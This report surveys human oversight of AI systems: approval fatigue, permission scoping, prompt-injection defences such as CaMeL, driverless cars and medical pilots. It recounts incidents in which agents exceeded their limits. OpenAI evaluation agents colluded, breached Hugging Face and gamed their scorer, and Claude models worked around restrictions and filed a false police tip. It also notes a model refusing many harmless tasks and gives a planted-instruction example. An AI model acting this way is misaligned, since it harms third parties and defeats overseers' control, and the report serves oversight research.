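Fatigue also seems to affect people who review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust. The study had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule this out.

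When a reviewer's attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending the reviewer all 125 actions in a difficult test set let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest let 42% through, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived.

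Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Nobody has yet fitted such a curve to data from real reviewers. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, which suggests that the real curve may start much lower.

### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's field study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users gradually shift from approving each action to supervising the agent. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next stop), compared with 5% for newer users.

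People who interrupt an agent are watching it, but they are not necessarily catching dangers. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

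The study also examined 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, though less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

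These figures count actions, not jobs, so agents that take many small steps weigh more heavily. If one coding agent edits files 990 times and ten other agents each send one email, only 1% of the actions are irreversible, even though ten of the eleven agents took only irreversible actions. Software accounted for nearly half of the study's sample, and code edits are unusually easy to undo. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. The study covers one company's customers and could not reliably separate real work from tests.

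Asking people only about the 0.8% of actions they can't undo could still save attention. In this sample, that would have meant about 8,000 requests instead of nearly a million. Reversibility can't be the only test, though, because a reversible action may do great damage before anyone reverses it.

### Whether human review improves the result

Approval can also make results worse, when people overrule an AI that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is fairly close to approval.

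The combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended heavily on who was stronger:

| Comparison | Effect of combining them, in standard deviations |
|---|---:|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
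| Against the better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the same kind of AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

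Review can become harmful as AI improves. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 3% of the correct answers helps as long as the AI is wrong more than about 5.7% of the time. Below that rate, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

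Average accuracy counts all errors equally. If the mistakes a reviewer corrects are much more serious than the ones the reviewer introduces, review can be worth keeping even when it lowers average accuracy. The experiments mostly measured performance on ordinary tasks, so they are weak evidence about how well people would stop a rare disaster or an AI that was trying to deceive them. They also predate most current AI agents.

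### Medical trials with and without clinicians

Later medical studies show the same difficulty. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model still worked through the whole case, so most of the original work remained. They averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, a difference that could easily have been chance.

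A better way of combining clinicians' judgment with AI can improve results. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI first assessed cases independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the teams was not statistically significant. Physicians Practice (2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no general advantage for physicians working with AI over AI alone.

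The strongest evidence for keeping people involved comes from pooling their opinions with those of AI systems. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI alone because the two made different kinds of mistakes. A clinician's independent opinion therefore seems more useful than their approval of the AI's answer, though it takes more of their time.

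Clinicians can also stop specific mistakes. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports a study of nine primary care physicians, one of whom rejected the AI's advice to start thyroid medication before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physicians generally adopted useful suggestions and made few harmful changes.

BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that written cases leave out much of medicine. A trial in real primary care, where clinicians made the final decisions, found that an AI tool improved those decisions. It is harder to establish whether patients benefited. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* explains that serious outcomes are so rare in primary care that a study might need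 more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect.

Breast cancer screening offers better evidence because researchers can count the cancers. In standard European screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either standard reading or AI-supported reading, in which AI sent low-risk mammograms to a single radiologist and helped with detection. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI support reduced reading by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, with no increase in false alarms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that over two years, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group.

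Standard double reading has two people read each mammogram, so AI can remove at most half of the readings if one person must still read every mammogram. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement in which no person reads the mammograms that AI classes as low-risk. They applied it and standard double reading in parallel to the mammograms of 31,301 women. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), the AI arrangement reduced workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers detected from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But doctors would also have called back 14.8% more women for further tests, and the trial failed to show that this rate was acceptably close to the standard one.

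If radiologists' reading time were the only bottleneck, a 44% cut would let them screen about 1.8 times as many women, and a 63.6% cut about 2.7 times as many. The second AI system has more authority, because it can decide that no radiologist needs to read a scan. Its task is still very narrow, and the gain over the Swedish arrangement is incremental. The comparison is rough because the two trials had different designs.

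### Tactical and strategic decisions

People can stay involved in AI research without approving routine steps. Drexler distinguishes three roles they can play. Participants do some of the work and may slow it down. People who give guidance set the goals and judge the results. Monitors watch for danger, for example by tracking how the systems use resources and what newly developed systems can do, and intervene if necessary. People could set a target in the evening, let an AI system test thousands of training methods overnight, and examine the results in the morning.

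Drexler thinks people can guide and monitor AI research from outside the research loop, so they need not delay it. The argument covers only basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, because the products of that research need not act on the world directly. Applications that affect people raise other concerns and often need much more human involvement. Even in basic research, monitors can help only if they notice and understand a problem before the system moves on.

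Drexler distinguishes between tactical and strategic decisions in competitive fields. Tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or placing a trade, often have to be made so fast that anyone who waits for human approval will lose. Strategic decisions usually allow time to think. An AI that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options, so people can use its ability and still make the choice themselves. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority.

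Missile defence may not leave enough time for a person to approve each launch. If radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre per second, the defenders have 30 seconds. If tracking and interception take 20 seconds, a person has 10 seconds to approve the launch of an interceptor. That may be enough for one missile but not for forty at once. Commanders can instead decide beforehand which area to defend and what counts as a target, and leave each launch to the computer.

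Nuclear strategy, which Drexler uses as an example of human control, is a harder case. American planners have revised their strategy over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. People can deliberate over this strategy and approve it in advance, but someone still has to judge whether a particular warning is real. That judgement is as urgent as a tactical decision and has far greater consequences. Letting an AI make it would give the AI authority over one of the least reversible acts.

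Drexler also suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of options and quickly choose one by instinct. The evidence on approval fatigue makes this much less reassuring, because a leader who chooses in seconds from a list an AI prepared may contribute little more than the testers who approved dangerous commands.

A trading firm can choose its strategy and how much it is willing to lose, and let software place the orders. In a field study, Anthropic found a group of agent actions that involved trading cryptocurrency with high autonomy, but could not tell whether the trades were real. People who only monitor such a system may react too late. A faulty program that makes 1,000 trades a second and loses one dollar on each would lose $300,000 in the five minutes a supervisor might need to stop it.

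Trading needs speed largely because firms compete. A firm that approves every order by hand loses business to faster firms, but if all of them slowed down, the public might lose very little. Missile defence needs speed because incoming missiles arrive quickly, and slowing the defences wouldn't change that. The benefits of tactical authority therefore justify it much more easily in missile defence than in trading.

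### Fewer and larger approvals

Most of these arrangements replace many small approvals with a few large ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that AI companies are moving toward this, with people reviewing plans before work starts and agents flagging irreversible actions.

In a hypothetical example, an AI takes 24 minutes and 1,000 actions to finish a job that would take a person 40 hours. Eight of the actions are irreversible, in line with the share in Anthropic's sample. The other figures are invented.

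| What people approve | Approval time | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every action, one minute each | 1,000 min | 1,024 min | 2.3 |
| Every action, ten seconds each | 167 min | 191 min | 13 |
| The plan (10 min) and eight irreversible actions (2 min each) | 26 min | 50 min | 48 |
| Nothing | 0 min | 24 min | 100 |

Carefully approving every action loses nearly all of the speed. Approving only the plan and the irreversible actions keeps about half of it, and lets the reviewer give each important decision more attention than a quick click. For a job like this, most of the delay comes from approving steps that hardly matter.

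In medicine, Google's diagnostic system AMIE worked under a similar arrangement in simulated text consultations. It questioned the patients but left all individual medical advice to a physician, who approved it afterwards. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found that the supervising physicians strongly preferred these consultations to ones that other clinicians had conducted under the same rules. But the paper acknowledges that the system's performance still needs work. A physician who reviews a consultation only after it ends may also fail to notice that the AI left out a question it should have asked.

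Reviewing the plan and the finished work can likewise miss what happens in between. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. An agent could deliver a good program after copying confidential files to the wrong place. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead, but the automated check blocked it. A user who had approved a plan to share the report would not have foreseen that step.

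Broader approvals are also vaguer. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its early automated check had allowed, it found that the check had usually identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a piece of work doesn't clearly authorize overwriting its history. A person who approves a broader decision leaves more of these judgements to the AI, which gives it more authority in practice.

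## Permissions and operating domains fixed in advance

People can also set limits on an AI system before it starts work, instead of approving its actions as they come up. The system then acts freely within those limits, and the software around it blocks anything else. An office agent might be given access to one folder and one email address, while a driverless car might be allowed to drive anywhere in a city.

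Permissions and operating domains fixed in advance limit how much harm an AI system can do, as long as they hold. They also block any useful work that turns out to require something outside them.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the security rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the rule to Saltzer and Schroeder's work in 1975 and explains that companies grant access by role instead because nobody could give an employee new permissions for every task. An accountant, for example, can open the same files all year. An AI agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out new permissions for each task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that permissions also change as the task develops, with explicit authorization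 for any increase.

Suppose a furniture maker asks an agent to compare quotes from three timber suppliers and email the result to Priya, who runs the workshop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which least privilege can apply. The company might set them like this:

| Level | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | Reading files, creating a document, sending email | Payments, deleting files, web browsing |
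| When it may use a tool | One email, once the comparison exists | Emails at any other point |
| Details of each use | The Quotes folder; Priya's address | The Payroll folder; any other address |
| Data that comes back | Prices and delivery terms | Suppliers' bank details |
| Helper agents | Reading the three quotes | Sending email |

Someone could hide text in a quote instructing any AI that reads it to forward the company's customer list, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. Even if the agent mistook the text for an instruction, its permissions wouldn't allow it to open the customer list or write to a stranger. These limits don't prevent errors within them, so the agent could still send Priya the wrong prices.

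### Needs that nobody foresaw

Suppose one quote leaves out the delivery charge and refers to a price list in the Contracts folder, which the agent can't open. The agent can send an incomplete comparison or ask for access. The company could have avoided the delay by giving the agent access to its whole drive from the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that developers are tempted to grant such broad access because much of an agent's value comes from its flexibility. It recommends judging a permission system by how often it refuses legitimate requests as well as by the attacks it stops.

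*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) gives an idea of how often a permission list is incomplete. Software drafted a list of the website operations each task might need, and nobody revised it. The lists were complete for 18 of 25 tasks from one benchmark and 18 of 26 from another, so nearly three in ten tasks would have lacked a permission they needed.

Long tasks are more exposed to this problem. If a list covers each step with probability *q*, and the steps are independent, a task of *n* steps meets no refusal with probability *q*ⁿ. For a list that covers 98% of steps:

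| Steps in the task | Chance of no refusal | Average number of refusals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 |

Most 100-step jobs fail if a single denied permission ends the task. If a person can grant the missing permissions, the same job needs about two requests, compared with 100 when someone approves every step. Rigid permissions can therefore prevent far more jobs from being completed than permissions that allow exceptions.

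*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simulation of restrictions that follow sensitive data from one step to the next. The simulation ran 500 random task structures for each task length, from 4 to 20 tool uses, on teams of five agents, with one tool in each task marked as sensitive. Longer chains of interdependent steps lost more usefulness, but the loss also depended on how the agents were connected. A company might therefore reduce this loss by reorganizing its agents, without loosening any rule.

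*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes giving agents extra authority for a short time. The furniture maker's agent could get permission to read the price list for ten minutes, as long as the company had put that folder inside an outer boundary. Each temporary permission would use up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions and repeated requests would use up more. Once the budget ran out, the agent would return to its original permissions. Nobody has yet shown that such a budget reduces excess access without getting in the way of legitimate work.

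### CaMeL and its successors

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark that measures both how much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness and how much harm the restriction prevents. It contains 97 realistic user tasks and 70 tools in four simulated settings: office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. Testers plant hostile instructions in the data, then record whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it follows the planted instructions.

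CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects an agent by separating planning from reading. With the timber quotes, it would work in three steps:

1. A planning model sees only the company's request. It writes a short program that opens the three files, extracts the prices, makes a table and emails it to Priya.
2. A second, "quarantined" model reads the quotes and extracts the prices. It has no tools of its own.
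3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks the company's rules, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

A hostile line in a quote could corrupt a price but could not add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing it before the system opened the quotes. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth.

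Later tests found larger losses in harder settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which a coordinating agent hands parts of a job to specialists. It tested five language models on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

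In a separate set of office tasks adapted from AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent passed outside text to another as part of an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels. It stopped every attack in the test but lowered task success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

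The models differed widely in how much protection they needed, which the averages don't show. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The restriction therefore made GPT-5.5 less useful without preventing any harm that this test could detect.

A more determined attacker might still get through. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models obeyed planted instructions between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time. At 0.5%, an agent that read 1,000 hostile documents would obey about five of them. That rate might be tolerable for an agent that books restaurants but not for one that can empty a bank account, so the case for structural limits depends heavily on what the agent can access.

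*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to anticipate every pop-up and unexpected menu. The paper's system, CaMeL-NOVA, does this with a branching plan. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, another check compares the description with a condition the planner predicted, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

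The losses were much larger here. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without restrictions, the restricted version completed 31 with its first plan and 62 with at least one of five plans. A user would have to recognize which of the five attempts had worked and undo whatever the others had changed, so the restricted agent is probably between 28% and 57% as useful in practice as the unrestricted one.

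### The tasks that lose most

Restriction affected some applications much more than others. These are Foerster and colleagues' results on the same 109 tasks for six of the applications, allowing five plans per task:

| Application | Completed under restriction |
|---|---:|
| Visual Studio Code (programming) | 11 of 12 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 7 of 8 |
| Chrome (web browsing) | 8 of 14 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 7 of 17 |
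| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 4 of 13 |
| VLC (video) | 0 of 4 |

The samples are small, but both research teams point to the same cause. Performance drops most when the next step depends on something the agent learns along the way. A planner can easily prepare for "book the hotel if it costs less than $200" by writing both branches beforehand, but it can't prepare for "do whatever the client's email asks", because the email contains the steps.

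Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most failures on ordinary tasks to plans that the system fixed before it saw any data. Some of these failures were easy to miss. When an agent could not find records for the exact machine or dates requested, it sometimes returned records for similar ones, and the system continued with its plan as though they were correct. If a manager asked about June and got July's figures without a warning, the restriction to a fixed plan would have produced a wrong answer that looked complete.

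Newer designs reduce the loss. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner called PRUDENTIA, which completes more data-dependent tasks than rival designs when people can step in only a few times. *SPIDES* (2026) reports that web-browsing agents using its defence completed 92.0% to 98.7% of such tasks, depending on the model, but the test included only 15 of these tasks, too few to show that the problem is solved.

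The benchmarks also have faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that in some AgentDojo tests the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the contents of a bill it was supposed to pay, so no agent could finish the task. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gap between predictable and data-dependent tasks is much larger.

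These results suggest that a tight cap on harm keeps most of the benefit in office work with predictable steps. An assistant that has to read, react and change course loses much more of the benefit under such a cap, at least with the designs tested so far. Stronger models lost less, so this loss may shrink as planning improves.

### Driverless cars

A wider kind of limit lets a system act without approval under stated conditions, called its operating domain. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the largest test of this. Its cars turn and change lanes without approval from a passenger or supervisor, but regulators decide where they can carry passengers and which vehicles the company can use.

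Waymo has expanded its operating domain in steps. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads. On January 28, Waymo applied to serve more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new type of vehicle. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved both requests on August 14, more than six months later.

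Waymo's safety record inside its operating domain is good. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes in 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, which implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

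Both comparisons measure fairly common harms. In the United States, about one person dies in traffic for every 80 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of average driving would involve only three or four deaths. That is too few to measure driverless cars' effect on deaths precisely, and the comparisons provide almost no evidence about rare failures that could affect many cars at once, such as a faulty software update.

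Waymo's freeway service revealed a weakness in the definition of its operating domain. The company began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. Its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes one car on April 11 and five on April 19 that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the company stopped freeway trips in May, worked on the problem and began resuming them on July 29.

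The same kind of failure happened again in November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, but it then paused freeway trips in its other markets too. Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered them in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

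A construction crew can close a permitted road overnight. Waymo's cars had permission to use Route 101, but some could not reliably tell when that permission should have lapsed. A better limit would depend on current conditions as well as location, though the car would still have to recognize those conditions. California now requires Waymo to show that its system can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before its cars return to the freeways.

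The ban covered only one kind of driving. Waymo continued to carry passengers on city streets, where Fortune reported that it was providing more than half a million rides a week. Passengers lost faster routes and some long trips became impractical, but most of the service survived the sudden cut in the cars' authority. Driverless taxis can be given more or less authority in many steps, and there is no obvious point at which a small cut would remove most of the benefit.

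### Prescriptions in Utah

In a narrower example from medicine, Utah began a one-year pilot in October 2026 that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system works from structured medical information and photographs of the patient's face. It can choose only from approved topical treatments and can't treat severe acne.

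Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's prescriptions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample each week |

As in a drug trial, the first 500 patients can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If none of the 500 is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Most of the protection here comes from the short list of treatments, because even a bad choice among mild skin creams is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

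Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. They would have done something different in the rest, though two competent dermatologists may also disagree. The company aims to provide treatment within minutes to patients who might otherwise wait for it or never receive it. If most of those patients have mild acne, the narrow list preserves most of this benefit, but someone with severe acne gets almost none of it and still needs a doctor.

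Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and then a random sample of about 10%. Once random sampling begins, any single wrong renewal has about a 90% chance of escaping review. If a fault produces 30 wrong renewals, there is about a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated faults than isolated ones.

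Physicians disagree about whether Utah moved too fast. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department describes the pilots as temporary relief from state rules and says joining one is not an endorsement of the technology. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can't waive federal law and asks whether the acne system counts as a medical device that needed federal review.

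### Trading under position limits

Financial firms have given software authority within fixed limits for decades. A trading program can buy and sell without human approval for each trade, but a position limit caps how much it may hold. If the cap is $2 million and prices fall 10%, the program loses at most about $200,000 on shares it owns. The limit doesn't slow individual trades, so the firm keeps the speed that made automation worthwhile.

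In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital had such a limit, but it was not connected to the software it was supposed to restrain. A technician had mistakenly left old code on one of the firm's eight order-routing servers, and on August 1 a new feature accidentally activated it. While processing 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million and soon needed a rescue.

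Knight had a limit that should have stopped this. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm found that the account where the trades piled up had a $2 million position limit. By the time staff stopped the server, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the limit. No software blocked new orders when the account exceeded its limit, so employees had to watch a screen, remember the limit and intervene themselves. The system had also sent 97 internal emails that mentioned the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

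A limit built into the order software would have prevented most of Knight's loss, while the same limit written only in a risk manual would not have. Knight's old code did not search for ways around rules, but an AI agent looking for ways to finish its task can test a limit much more than that code did.

### Limits an agent is told about and limits it cannot cross

A company can restrict an agent by instructing it not to open the Payroll folder, or by giving it an account without access to that folder. The instruction works only if the agent follows it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that mechanisms like the account restriction hold whatever the model does.

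Training can make agents better at following limits. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small language model on 1,500 tasks, penalizing it for using more authority than each task needed. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded without overstepping rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, which would still mean about 79 errors in 10,000 opportunities to overstep. They conclude that such training is a useful extra layer but doesn't replace permission checks and isolation.

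Events in the summer of 2026 tested both kinds of limit on much more capable systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an AI evaluation organization, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood Research, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

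These agents had permission only to complete a test inside separate computing environments, not to touch another company's systems. Their isolation from one another failed, so they could do much more harm than their written permissions suggested. Anyone estimating H(*a*), the worst harm under an arrangement, has to consider what the agents can actually reach, not just what their operators meant to allow.

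Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports related failures at Anthropic, where some models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The operators believed the models could not leave the test environment, but that limit was not in place for those tests.

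In October, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

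By doing so, Anthropic replaced an instruction with a barrier. The change clearly illustrates a drawback of restriction, because researchers can no longer use those evaluations to see how a model handles the live web. They can build copies of websites, but the copies may lack the surprises that made the real sites informative.

Barriers also need checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case in which a model broke through Anthropic's isolation software to reach unauthorized outside resources. It did find models using mistakes in how people had set up the software, though none of those led to a compromise outside. Anthropic has also added an automated monitor that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

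*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that this kind of protection should keep working as AI improves, because even a very capable agent can't misuse a password that isn't there. This partially answers Yudkowsky's view that a sufficiently capable AI can do what nobody has authorized. The argument is correct about the missing password, but a more capable agent is also better at finding a forgotten password elsewhere, a fault in the software, or a person willing to help. The incidents of 2026 suggest that such gaps are common even at companies that specialize in AI, so the strength of a barrier depends on how thoroughly people have tested it against agents at least as capable as the one it contains.

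### Wider authority as trust grows

Limits fixed in advance can be loosened later. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic says it expects to widen the range of actions AI systems can take on their own as trust in their values and behaviour grows. For now, it asks Claude to put safety first when its aims conflict, and in particular not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Its stated reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing.

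Under the constitution, when Claude meets a barrier such as a refused permission, it should also be wary of concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply, and reporting that it can't do the task is much better than getting around the safeguard. The behaviour that Anthropic described in October is close to the opposite. The constitution is itself a limit that Claude is told about, and training had not made Claude follow it reliably enough for Anthropic to leave live internet access in place.

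Anthropic's constitution calls granting AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power a substantially further step than widening their freedom to act. It says such decisions warrant extreme caution and that the company wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. If authority is revocable, people can correct a mistake about how far to trust a system. But the system can still do irreversible damage before anyone withdraws that authority, so its individual actions still need limits.

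Whether a regulator can revoke authority in practice depends on what alternatives people have, as well as on the wording of the permit. California took Waymo's cars off the freeways six days after the Route 101 incident, and passengers could still use city streets, other taxis or their own cars. If a city had let its buses and taxis disappear because driverless cars were cheaper, the regulator could still legally ban driverless cars, but doing so would leave people stranded.

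## Formal models of discretion and harm

Anthropic expects to widen Claude's authority as trust grows, but this doesn't settle how much authority a given level of trust justifies. Economists have studied a version of this question since the 1970s, and AI researchers later developed their own models. The models relate a system's discretion, the range of choices it may make without asking, to the harm it could do.

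### Optimal delegation

In the economists' model, a principal has the right to make a decision, and an agent (often a person) knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to behave differently, only choose which decisions to allow. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in the late 1970s. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on the subject, he showed that the agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

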